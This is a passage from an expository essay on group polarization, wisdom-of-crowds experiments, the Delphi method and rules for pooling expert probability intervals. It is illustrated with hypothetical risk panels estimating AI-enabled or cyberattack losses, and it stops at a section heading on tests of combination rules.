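In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that groups accepted riskier options after discussion than their members had accepted alone. Researchers called this the risky shift. Neither an equal-weight average nor a cluster of like-minded people can explain why a whole group would move in one direction. Groups whose members leaned towards caution became more cautious, so a broader term replaced the original name. **Group polarization**, as EBSCO's reference article *Group Polarization* explains, is the shift of a group's average, after discussion, further in the direction it already leaned.

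Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed in 1969 that the effect extended beyond risk. They had 140 male secondary school students discuss the French president Charles de Gaulle and Americans, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. The students became more favourable to de Gaulle and more hostile to Americans. David Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed the research in 1976 and concluded that the average of a group's opinions reliably shifts towards the side its members already favour.

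Psychologists have two main explanations for these shifts. One is the persuasive arguments theory of Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur (1977). According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making*, it holds that members hear new arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose each of five experts knows three reasons to expect high losses and one reason to expect low losses. If the reasons for high losses are all different and the reason for low losses is the same, everyone will know fifteen reasons to expect high losses and one to expect low losses after a full discussion. If all five had started with the same four reasons, discussion would have added none and the theory would predict no shift.

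The other explanation is social comparison. People want to see themselves, and be seen by others, as holding the view their group admires at least as strongly as other members do. A member who thought they were unusually worried about a risk may discover that everyone is worried, and take a more extreme position to keep their place. Learning the others' positions is enough to cause this shift, even without any arguments. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization*, which summarises 11 experiments mostly conducted in West Germany, uses both theories to interpret its findings. The two processes can operate in the same meeting.

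A shift in a risk panel's estimates can be justified when it comes from new and independent arguments, but a shift that comes from members comparing their views with those of others is not based on any evidence about the risk. The panel's report will look the same in both cases unless the organisers record which arguments members heard for the first time.

Group polarization usually makes each group more united and widens the distance between groups, although the word suggests one group splitting into opposing camps. For example, two panels that separately estimate the chance of some AI-enabled attack in the next decade could each move toward agreement while their estimates move further apart.

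| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical panel | 5%, 10%, 15% | 4%, 5%, 6% |
| Worried panel | 30%, 40%, 50% | 55%, 60%, 65% |
| Spread within the sceptical panel | 10 points | 2 points |
| Spread within the worried panel | 20 points | 10 points |
| Gap between the panels' averages | 30 points | 55 points |
| Spread across all six people | 45 points | 61 points |

Each chair could truthfully report that discussion had reduced disagreement, even though disagreement among all six experts had grown. Anyone who read only one panel's report could not tell. A narrow spread within a panel is therefore weak evidence of agreement in the field, especially if the organisers picked members from one school of thought.

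The legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicted in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) that people who consider global warming a serious problem will insist on severe measures after talking to one another. In *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000), he included regulatory commissions and multi-judge courts among the groups that can polarize this way. Sunstein, David Schkade and Lisa Ellman later tested the idea on US federal appeals judges, who sit in threes. In many areas of law, judges voted more ideologically when presidents of the same party had appointed all three. These judges are experienced professionals with a duty to be impartial, so expertise alone does not seem to prevent the effect.

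Sunstein's examples, however, concern attitudes and votes, and do not apply straightforwardly to numerical estimates. An attitude scale has a neutral midpoint, so a group can lean one way or the other, but an estimate of 40 billion dollars in losses has no such midpoint. For probabilities, the relevant midpoint can be unclear. If a panel's average is a 10% chance of catastrophe, polarization away from 50% would lower it, but polarization could raise it if members see themselves as more worried than a public that would say 1%. The theory gives a clear prediction only if we know what the members regard as the middle. Attitudes also have no correct answer, so the classic experiments could not show whether groups had moved towards the truth.

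Whether people exchange numbers or reasons may matter too. In Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s, people in a dark room estimated how far a point of light had moved, and their estimates converged as they heard one another's figures. The Macmillan chapter notes that Sherif's participants, unlike those in the polarization studies, did not reach consensus through discussion. Hearing numbers may therefore mainly draw people together, while arguing over reasons can also shift the group as a whole.

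### Experiments with numerical estimates

When a question has a known numerical answer, researchers can measure a group's spread and accuracy separately. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich for twelve sessions of twelve. The students answered six factual questions, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's estimates on others, and nothing on the rest. They sat in separate cubicles, could not talk, and earned money for answers close to the truth.

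In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of a group's estimates but did not significantly reduce the error of their average. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's estimates. The researchers scored each group from 6, if the truth lay between the two middle estimates, down to 0, if it lay outside all of them. Groups that saw others' estimates scored about one point lower than groups that did not. Seeing others' estimates also made people more confident.

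An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use, the diversity prediction theorem, shows what must happen in such a case:

(error of the average)² = average of the members' squared errors − variance of the estimates

In the four-expert example, suppose losses come to 65 billion dollars. Before the discussion, the members' squared errors average 975 and the variance of their estimates is 875. The difference, 100, is the square of the group average's 10-billion error. After one round of averaging, the figures are 135 and 35, so the difference is still 100. Every member but C is now closer to the truth, but the group average is still off by 10 billion. The range of estimates has also narrowed from 20–100, which includes 65, to 48–64, which does not.

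The identity also shows that Lorenz's results were better for individuals than the paper's title suggests. If the variance falls and the error of the average stays the same, the members' individual errors must have fallen on average. Simon Farrell's 2011 reanalysis confirmed that they had. After the exchange, a decision-maker who consults one member at random is better off, one who uses the panel's average gains nothing, and one who treats the spread as a measure of uncertainty is worse off.

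Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger experiment in which averages did improve. They placed 1,040 people in online networks of 40 and had another 320 answer alone. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In some networks everyone had four connections. In others, one randomly chosen person was connected to everybody and the rest saw only that person's answer. The table gives the changes from the first estimate to the third, in standard deviations of the first estimates.

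| | Everyone equally connected | One central person | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.96 to 0.55 | fell by 42% | 0.97 to 0.95 |
| Error of the group's average | 0.70 to 0.62 | no reliable change | 0.69 to 0.68 |

In the equally connected networks, the average became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups. The averaging model explains this if people with better estimates change their minds less, because they then have more influence on the group's final estimate. Participants whose first answers were more accurate did make smaller revisions, even after the researchers allowed for how far each person's estimate was from their neighbours' estimates. In a dissertation of the same title, Becker (2018) reports a correlation of 0.71 between the strength of this pattern in a group and how much the group improved.

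The networks with a central person reached almost the same degree of agreement, but their accuracy depended on that person. The error of the average fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away. Choosing a better central person would not have been easy, since participants' accuracy on one type of question hardly predicted their accuracy on another (correlations of 0.03 to 0.04). Experts working within their own field are probably more consistent, but a panel chair can still be a specialist in only one part of the question.

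Even the successful groups ended with a misleading spread of estimates, because the spread fell by 43% while the error of their average fell by about a tenth. The average was typically wrong by about 0.7 standard deviations of the group's estimates at the start and about 1.1 at the end.

In both experiments people saw only numbers, but Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people talk in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on answers to four of the questions, and afterward everyone answered all eight again alone. The main analysis used the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete answers.

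Individual errors fell by 31% on the questions that groups discussed. On the questions they had not discussed, aggregating people's second answers reduced error by less than 3%, so a second attempt alone did not explain the gain. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants most often said they had reached agreement by sharing arguments and reasoning together.

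Navajas and colleagues found the same pattern as in the two invented AI panels. Estimates moved closer together within groups, while the groups' averages moved further apart, which the researchers link to group polarization. The separation was useful here because different groups were wrong in different directions, so averaging across them cancelled some of the error. The average of five revised estimates, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the whole audience's first estimates.

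A single group's agreed answer did not show this benefit. It was no better than the average of five independent first estimates, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Most risk panels are a single group, but the experiment gives more support to holding several separate discussions and combining their results. Comparing the groups' results would also show how much a panel's conclusion depends on who took part.

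### Why the experiments disagree about accuracy

All three experiments found that the spread of estimates narrows within a group. Their results conflict on whether the average improves, and sample size may explain some of the conflict. Lorenz's groups did improve slightly, and Becker argues that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the size he would expect.

The effect of discussion also depends on the starting estimates. Discussion can correct a group's average if most members are wrong in the same direction, but if their errors already cancel out, it can only preserve or worsen an average that is close to the truth. This affects how much influence any one person should have. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization, the concentration of influence in a few people, the key network property for crowd accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian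 and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of centralization depends on the starting estimates. Centralization makes a group less accurate if its estimates start out centred on the truth, but may make it more accurate if they start out biased.

A panel cannot tell which of these situations it is in without knowing the answer. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves that influence produces the best possible group estimate only when each member's share of it is exactly proportional to their accuracy. It also shows that if every allocation of influence with a given ranking of members improves the group's estimate, every allocation with the reverse ranking makes it worse. Seniority and fluency are reasonable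 grounds for influence only if they correlate with accuracy on the question at hand.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that, in an experiment modelled on anonymous expert surveys, group accuracy depended strongly on how tricky a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. When a question is merely hard, people may know that they are guessing and defer to someone who knows. When it is tricky, the people who resist influence can be the ones who are wrong, and the mechanism behind Becker's improvements then makes the group less accurate. Estimates of a new technology's risks could easily be tricky in this sense, since experts may rely on a precedent that no longer applies.

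Like-minded groups do not always move apart, even on politically charged questions. In a 2019 experiment by Becker, Ethan Porter and Centola, groups made up only of Democrats or only of Republicans exchanged numerical estimates on such questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that social influence made the groups more accurate and reduced polarization. Sunstein's prediction therefore may not hold for every panel of allies. The questions concerned facts that researchers could look up, however, and members saw one another's numbers without debating them. A panel that spends a day discussing speculative scenarios has much more room to accumulate one-sided arguments.

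### Agreeing before the facts come out

Groups can also converge too early, while some members still hold information that would have changed the result. *Four Failures of Deliberating Groups* (Sunstein and Hastie, 2008) lists this among the ways deliberation goes wrong. In an experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985), groups had to choose a student president. Most members arrived preferring a weaker candidate and found that the others agreed, so the facts in favour of the best candidate, which were scattered among the members, rarely changed the result.

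Even by chance, a group is more likely to discuss facts that many of its members know. Suppose each of five panel members has a 20% chance of mentioning any given fact that they know. A fact that all five know comes up with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, while a fact that only one knows comes up 20% of the time. With ten members, a fact that everyone knows comes up 89% of the time, but a fact that only one knows still comes up 20% of the time. Inviting more experts therefore adds unshared knowledge to the panel without making any particular piece of it more likely to be mentioned.

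Early agreement removes the reason to keep talking. Sunstein and Hastie describe cascades, in which later speakers follow earlier ones instead of disclosing what they know. If the first two experts estimate losses at 20 billion dollars, a third whose evidence points to 60 billion may assume that the others know something more and say 25 billion. The fourth speaker then sees three people in near agreement, and the final spread is narrow because the panel never heard the evidence for 60 billion. Collecting every member's estimate and reasons before anyone speaks would at least preserve that evidence.

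## What anonymous Delphi rounds do to disagreement

Collecting estimates before anyone speaks preserves the first answers, but a dominant member can still sway the meeting that follows. The **Delphi method** replaces the meeting with a questionnaire. Panel members answer it separately, an organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the members answer again, usually several times. The spread between experts almost always falls from one round to the next. The group's median often moves closer to the truth too, but by much less than the fall in spread suggests.

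### A Delphi exercise, round by round

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter. The panel was made up of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, and the study stayed secret for ten years, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) describe the method as a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between, meant to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts.

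Mukherjee (2017), in *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, gives the results of the five rounds, which were a week apart.

| Number of bombs | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 50 | 167 |
| Median | 200 | 276 |
| Highest estimate | 5,000 | 360 |
| Highest divided by lowest | 100 | 2.2 |

Nobody can say whether 276 was a better answer than 200, because the attack never happened. The final range also doesn't show how unsure each expert was, since all seven could have given a final estimate between 167 and 360 while thinking the true figure might well be 1,000. Mukherjee adds that the experts could have compromised their anonymity by talking between rounds, and that they may have agreed on a wrong number.

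Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, describes what became the usual procedure. The first questionnaire asks for numbers, such as the year when a technology will arrive. The organiser sends everyone the median and interquartile range and invites revisions. In later rounds, members whose answers are far from the median, for example outside the interquartile range, have to justify them. The organiser sends the panel a summary of these justifications, then collects and circulates counterarguments before asking for a final reappraisal. Organisers can vary the feedback, using individual estimates, summary statistics or arguments (*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*). The group's answer is usually the median of the last round, so members do not have to agree, and Dalkey considered some remaining spread normal.

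Organisers also differ on when to stop. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a fixed series of four questionnaires, while a forecasting textbook, OTexts' *The Delphi method*, has the organiser repeat the rounds until the consensus is satisfactory. With the second rule, a narrow final spread tells readers little, because the organiser would have kept going if it had been wide. A fixed number of rounds at least lets the spread come out however it comes out. Helmer did not treat lasting disagreement as a failure. In a passage that IFTF's *Future Now* quotes, he saw value in an exercise that ends with two opposed positions. (IFTF is the Institute for the Future, which he helped to found.)

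### Why the spread nearly always falls

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in most of RAND's exercises the spread of answers fell on every successive round, mainly between the first and second. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes RAND's largest set of experiments, in which groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The researchers collected about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

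The likelihood that a student would change an answer rose almost in a straight line with its distance from the median, up to about twice the gap between the median and the upper or lower quartile. Beyond that the relationship became erratic, probably in part because few answers were that far out. Many students moved exactly to the nearest quartile, so the summary seems to have given them a target. Less accurate students also changed their answers more often, which fits the idea that people who are guessing defer to the group.

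As with averaging, moving towards the median can narrow the spread without changing the group's answer. If five experts estimate cyberattack losses at 20, 35, 40, 60 and 100 billion dollars and each moves halfway to the median, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates halves but the median stays at 40. The median can improve only if an expert's new estimate crosses it.

Some of the narrowing would happen without feedback. In an experiment that Dalkey described in 1967, a control group of 11 people answered twenty questions a second time without seeing a summary or their own earlier answers. On all but two questions they converged about as much as the people who received feedback, and their second answers were just as accurate. People who make a wild first guess may think of something more sensible the second time. The feedback still had some effect. For the people who saw a summary,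 the middle half of the second answers lay inside the middle half of the first answers on all twenty questions, compared with only thirteen for the control group.

The spread can also fall because people drop out. Dropout was often heavy in early Delphi studies, and members who disagree have the most work because they have to write the justifications. A busy expert can avoid this work by moving inside the interquartile range or by not returning the next questionnaire. Suppose eight experts estimate losses of 20, 25, 30, 30, 40, 50, 90 and 100 billion dollars, and the two highest drop out. The interquartile range shrinks from 42.5 to 15 billion and the median falls from 35 to 30 billion, though nobody has changed their mind. An organiser can detect this by comparing the first and last answers of only the people who completed every round. In this example, that comparison would show no narrowing,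 because the remaining six had an interquartile range of 15 billion from the start.

### What a consensus test measures

Many organisers set a numerical test for consensus in advance. One common test requires the interquartile range of the answers to be below some limit. Another, used with rating scales, requires a certain share of the answers to be within one point of the median. Both use only the experts' best estimates, so they measure the spread between experts but not how unsure each expert is.

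Suppose two panels of five rate the severity of a risk from 1 to 9. Each panel declares consensus if the interquartile range of its ratings is at most one point and at least 80% of them are within a point of the median.

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Interquartile range | 1 | 3 |
| Share within one point of the median | 100% | 40% |
| Width of each expert's own 90% interval | 4 | 1 |
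| Result | Consensus | No consensus |

The first panel passes although every member is very unsure, and the second fails although every member is confident. The second panel's disagreement is probably more useful for a decision-maker to know about, because its members must have different evidence or assumptions. The interquartile range also ignores the top and bottom quarters of the panel, so the result would have been the same if the expert who said 8 had said 9, or the one who said 2 had said 1.

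Two of RAND's experiments suggest how much uncertainty this leaves out. Dalkey asked students for three figures per question: a middle estimate, a low one with a 25% chance that the truth was below it, and a high one with a 25% chance that the truth was above it. He turned each student's figures into a rough probability distribution and added the distributions together. On average, the result had a standard deviation three times that of the students' single best estimates. The students had no difficulty giving the three figures, so a Delphi organiser has little reason not to ask for them. Some modified versions of Delphi, such as the IDEA protocol, collect every expert's interval.

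A group's opinion of its own competence also provides information that the tests don't capture. In several of the experiments, students rated their confidence or competence on each question, usually from 1 to 5. One person's ratings were an unreliable guide to accuracy, with correlations that varied from 0.07 to 0.65 between groups. The group's average rating was a much better guide. Among first-round answers with an average rating of at least 3, the median was typically off by a factor of about 1.15 when the answers were closest together and almost 5 when they were furthest apart. Groups with similar spreads but lower ratings usually made larger errors.

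### Whether the final answers are more accurate

In the most cited summary of the evidence, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of using a group. Delphi groups did better than "statistical groups", whose members' estimates are combined without interaction, in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary groups that talk freely, they did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures.

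The 12-to-2 tally is stronger evidence than the 5-to-1 tally. If the methods were equally good and each untied study were a coin toss, a result at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 in Delphi's favour would happen less than 1% of the time, but one at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 would happen about 11% of the time. Counting wins also gives a small laboratory study as much weight as a large one and ignores the size of the gain. The studies also differed in what they called Delphi. Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991) had already warned in *Delphi* that the typical laboratory version departs from the original concept in important ways, including how expert the panelists are, which makes comparisons difficult. *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* (1996), a German assessment, described the evaluation of the method's quality as still incomplete, although by one estimate researchers had carried out about 1,500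 Delphi studies by 1979.

RAND's own experiments found modest gains in accuracy. Between the first and second rounds, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and did not change on 80. When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time, and losses did not outnumber gains in any of the eleven groups. Two smaller experiments suggest that the feedback was responsible, since groups that only reconsidered their answers did not improve overall. Their medians got better on nine questions and worse on nine in one experiment, and better on four and worse on seven in the other. This conflicts with the earlier control group that did as well without feedback, and each experiment had only about twenty questions, so none of these results is firm.

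Delphi also did somewhat better than discussion. Two groups of five graduate students each answered ten of twenty questions by questionnaire and the other ten in a structured discussion. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion answers on 7, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dalkey also reports a study by Robert Campbell in which groups forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups using any method they liked were more accurate on 2. When Campbell then had the Delphi groups meet in person to agree on some of their forecasts, they made most of those forecasts worse, whereas the other groups improved most of theirs by meeting.

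More rounds did not always improve accuracy. In the experiment with graduate students, the answers were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth and final round. Dalkey could not tell whether the students were tired or had run out of useful information. Continuing until the spread is small may therefore reduce accuracy.

The spread became a worse guide to accuracy on the second round. On the first round, the average error of the median rose in proportion to the standard deviation of the answers, so a group that disagreed more was, on average, further from the truth. Dalkey and Brown, in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, also found a link between spread and accuracy for short-range predictions. But on Dalkey's second round, a given spread went with a larger error than on the first. Dalkey concluded that the groups had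 converged too much, because their accuracy had not improved in step with their agreement. A panel that publishes only its final spread therefore leaves out the spread of its first answers, which is the better indicator of its likely error.

### Whether convergence is conformity

*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), published by RAND, which had developed Delphi, concluded that nobody should use it until experiments had shown its principles and methods to be scientifically tenable. Fred Woudenberg's 1991 review of the quantitative studies found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods of judgement. He thought that panelists converged mainly because seeing the summary statistics put pressure on them to conform.

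Anonymity removes some of the pressure to conform because panelists no longer know who is senior, but they still know where the majority stands. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright identify two pressures that remain, the wish to fit in with the others and the assumption that the others know something. They also warn that a panelist's confidence may signal status instead of expertise. In the multiple-choice experiment of *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants saw only a summary of the group's answers, yet social influence was still substantial.

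Defenders of Delphi reply that better-informed members revise less, so the group's estimates move towards those of the people who know most. In *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) studied how majority influence, expertise and confidence affect who revises.

In Dalkey's account, holdouts are the members who keep their first answers and swingers are the rest. Suppose two holdouts average 45 billion dollars and three swingers average 80 billion, so the group averages 66 billion. If the swingers move halfway towards the group average, they average 73 billion and the group averages 61.8 billion. If the truth is 50 billion, the group's error has fallen from 16 billion to 11.8 billion. If the truth is 70 billion, the swingers were the better-informed side, and the error has risen from 4 billion to 8.2 billion. The spread narrows by the same amount in both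 cases.

The reply depends on whether holdouts are more accurate, and in the first round of RAND's experiments they were. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth made larger changes. Dalkey described this as two forces, a pull towards the median and a weaker pull towards the true answer. The pull towards the true answer helps explain why the group improved more than the holdouts alone could account for. The whole group was more accurate than its holdouts on 94 questions in the first round and on 125 in the second.

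But holdouts also tended to be close to the median, and people close to the median have little reason to move, whatever they know. If the median is fairly accurate, they will look well informed simply because of where they started. The online experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola supports the defence better, because its more accurate participants revised less even after accounting for how far their estimates were from others'. Both experiments used questions with known answers, on which some participants could have relevant background knowledge. On tricky questions, the holdouts may be the ones who are wrong.

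The data therefore support the reply only in part. Better-informed people do move less on average, which probably accounts for some of Delphi's gains. But this cannot account for most of the convergence, because in RAND's data a student's distance from the median mattered far more than their distance from the truth.

### Replacing the median with reasons or facts

If the median influences members too strongly, organisers could send different feedback. Dalkey's first idea was to tell each person only their own percentile in the group, which would show whether their estimate was unusually high or low without giving them a number to copy. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tried this on twenty general-knowledge questions and found no improvement over sending the median and quartiles.

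Sharing reasons did not help in RAND's tests. In one experiment, students whose second answers fell outside the first-round interquartile range had to explain them, and the organisers circulated a summary of the explanations before the third round. A control group went through the same rounds without seeing any reasons. The answers of the group that saw reasons were no more accurate than the control group's and improved no more between rounds. In the Buenos Aires experiment, by contrast, groups of five greatly reduced their errors after talking for a minute. This may be because people in a conversation can question each other's reasons, while Delphi panelists receive an edited summary, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure. Researchers are still investigating what makes people revise in the right direction, which *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*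 (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) treats as the central question about such groups.

Dalkey suspected that the reasons failed because they were just more opinion, and that hard information might work better. The 1970 experiment also tested this. When the organisers sent participants one relevant fact along with the median and quartiles, accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount, and people changed more of their answers. A panel on a new risk will seldom have a decisive fact to circulate, but its organiser can ask members which measurements or incident records they based their estimates on and send those round with the numbers.

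## How the aggregation rule sets the width of the panel's range

To publish a single range, a panel has to combine its experts' intervals using a formula called an **aggregation rule**. Discussion changes the experts' intervals, but the rule determines how much of that change appears in the published range. The same discussion can narrow the range by more than a quarter under one rule and leave it unchanged under another.

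### The rules and their formulas

Most rules need each expert's full probability distribution, so to use them, an organiser who has only the ends of each expert's interval must assume a shape, such as a normal distribution. Let *F*ᵢ(*x*) be the probability that expert *i* gives to the quantity being *x* or less, and let *Q*ᵢ(*p*) be the value that the expert thinks the quantity has a probability *p* of falling below. The ends of a 90% interval are *Q*ᵢ(0.05) and *Q*ᵢ(0.95). Expert *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The examples here use equal weights.

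The **linear pool** averages the experts' probabilities:

*F*(*x*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ(*x*)

Drawing a value from the linear pool is like picking one expert at random and then drawing from that expert's distribution. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* and other recent work treat this pool as the standard choice.

**Quantile averaging** averages the experts' values at each percentile:

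*Q*(*p*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ*Q*ₙ(*p*)

For a 90% range, quantile averaging averages the experts' lower ends and averages their upper ends. The width of the panel's range is therefore always the average width of the experts' intervals, however far apart the experts are. In the opening cyberattack example, experts A, B and C gave ranges of 10–30, 30–50 and 50–70 billion dollars. Quantile averaging gives 30–50, the same range the members negotiated, while the linear pool gives about 14–66.

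The **logarithmic pool** multiplies the experts' probability densities, which measure how likely each expert thinks values near *x* are:

*f*(*x*) = *c* × *f*₁(*x*)^*w*₁ × … × *f*ₙ(*x*)^*w*ₙ

The constant *c* makes the total probability 1. If one expert considers a value almost impossible, the product is small there, so the logarithmic pool concentrates where the experts agree. For normal distributions with equal standard deviations, the logarithmic pool gives the same result as quantile averaging. When the standard deviations differ, it favours the surest expert. If one expert's estimate is 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and another's is 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the logarithmic pool centres on 1, while the linear pool and the quantile average both centre on 5. This is a drawback because the surest expert may only be the most overprecise.

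The **envelope** runs from the experts' lowest lower bound to their highest upper bound, which gave 10–70 in the opening example. It doesn't require probability distributions, and adding an expert can widen it but never narrow it.

**Trimming** leaves some experts out before averaging. Exterior trimming drops the outermost ones and usually narrows the range, while interior trimming drops the central ones and usually widens it. Taking the median is the most extreme form of exterior trimming.

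### Where the linear pool gets its extra width

The linear pool's variance has two parts. Suppose expert *i*'s distribution has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and let *M* be the weighted average of the means. The average square of a value drawn from that expert's distribution is σᵢ² + μᵢ². Averaging over the experts and subtracting *M*² gives

variance of the pool = Σ*w*ᵢ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − *M*² = Σ*w*ᵢσᵢ² + Σ*w*ᵢ(μᵢ − *M*)²

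The variance of the average of the experts' probability distributions is the average of their variances, which shows how unsure they are individually, plus the variance of their means, which shows how much they disagree. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that averaging their quantiles instead gives a variance that is never larger than the average of their variances and does not depend on how far apart their means are.

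The choice between the two rules therefore depends on how one interprets the disagreement. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, wrote about combining epidemic models when no outcomes are available to check the results. The linear pool suits cases where each prediction describes a different possible future, so the disagreement is part of the uncertainty. Quantile averaging suits cases where each prediction is a noisy estimate of one underlying distribution, so the disagreement should cancel out.

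Using quantile averaging in the wrong case can produce a range that every panel member thinks is almost certainly wrong. If only experts A and C sat on the cyberattack panel, the quantile average would again be 30–50 billion dollars. But A gives only a 5% chance to losses above 30 billion, and C gives only a 5% chance to losses below 50 billion, so each would give the panel's 90% range at most a 5% chance of containing the actual loss.

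### Five experts before and after a discussion

Suppose five experts hold normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The average of their variances is 1 and the variance of their means is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2, so the linear pool's variance is 3. If discussion then halves the distances between the means, so that they become −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the variance of the means falls to 0.5 and the pool's variance to 1.5.

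The pool is not a normal distribution, so its 5th percentile has to be calculated as the point below which the five experts' probabilities average 5%. Before discussion, that point is −2.8. The expert with the lowest estimate gives a 21.2% chance that the truth is below it, the next gives 3.6%, the middle one gives 0.3% and the other two give almost none, for an average of 5%. The range is symmetric around 0, so it runs from −2.8 to 2.8.

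The last column of the table adds a case like the New Zealand workshop, where the experts' estimates converged but their intervals widened. The distances between the means halve as before, but each expert's variance rises from 1 to 2.5.

| Width of the panel's 90% range | Before discussion | Estimates converge | Estimates converge and experts become less sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 7.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
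| Linear pool | 5.6 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Linear pool without the lowest and highest expert | 4.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Quantile average | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

When the estimates converge, the linear pool and the envelope narrow by more than a quarter, but the quantile average doesn't change because no expert has become surer. When the experts also become less sure, the linear pool and the envelope end up about as wide as they started, because the fall in disagreement offsets the rise in individual doubt. In the second case, a reader who saw only the linear pool would conclude that the discussion had done nothing, while a reader who saw only the quantile average would conclude that it had greatly increased the panel's uncertainty.

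The choice of rule also affects the range's width more than this discussion did. Before the discussion, the envelope was more than twice as wide as the quantile average. A panel that used the linear pool for its first round and quantile averaging for its last would report a fall from 5.6 to 3.3. With the linear pool in both rounds, the range would have fallen only to 4.0, and with quantile averaging in both, it would not have changed.

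### When pooling calibrated experts gives too wide a range

If every expert is well calibrated and their distributions differ, the linear pool is too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved a general version of this result in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. The truth is equally likely to fall at any percentile of a calibrated expert's distribution. Its percentile in the linear pool is the average of its percentiles in the experts' distributions, and that average is extreme only when most of the experts' percentiles are extreme in the same direction. The truth therefore falls in the pool's tails less often than it should.

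For example, suppose next year's cyberattack losses are the sum of bank losses and hospital losses, which vary independently and by the same amount. One expert knows the bank losses exactly, the other knows the hospital losses exactly, and each gives an honest 90% interval for the total. The truth's percentiles in the two experts' distributions are then independent, and its percentile in the pool is their average. That average is below 5 only if the two percentiles add up to less than 10, which happens 0.5% of the time. The same is true at the top end, so the pool's 90% range contains the truth 99% of the time. If the losses follow normal distributions, quantile averaging gives a range that contains the truth 98% of the time, which is only slightly closer to 90%.

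No averaging rule gets close to the best answer here, because the two experts would know the total exactly if they told each other what they knew. Gneiting and Ranjan note that combining the experts' information is ideal, and that combining their distributions is a substitute when that is impossible. This is the best argument for letting a panel talk before anyone applies a formula.

Real experts' ranges are usually too narrow, however, so the linear pool's extra width can be useful. For the earlier hypothetical panel of five, whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 45% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, quantile averaging gives a range that contains the truth 53% of the time. The linear pool's range also reflects the experts' disagreement, which is large because their errors are large, and it contains the truth nearly 80% of the time.

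If the five experts then all adopt the group's average estimate and keep their old interval widths, the linear pool no longer includes any disagreement and becomes identical to the quantile average. Its coverage falls from nearly 80% to 53% because discussion has removed the only part of the range that made up for the experts' overprecision. The panel's central estimate is exactly as accurate as before.

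### Tests of rules for combining intervals
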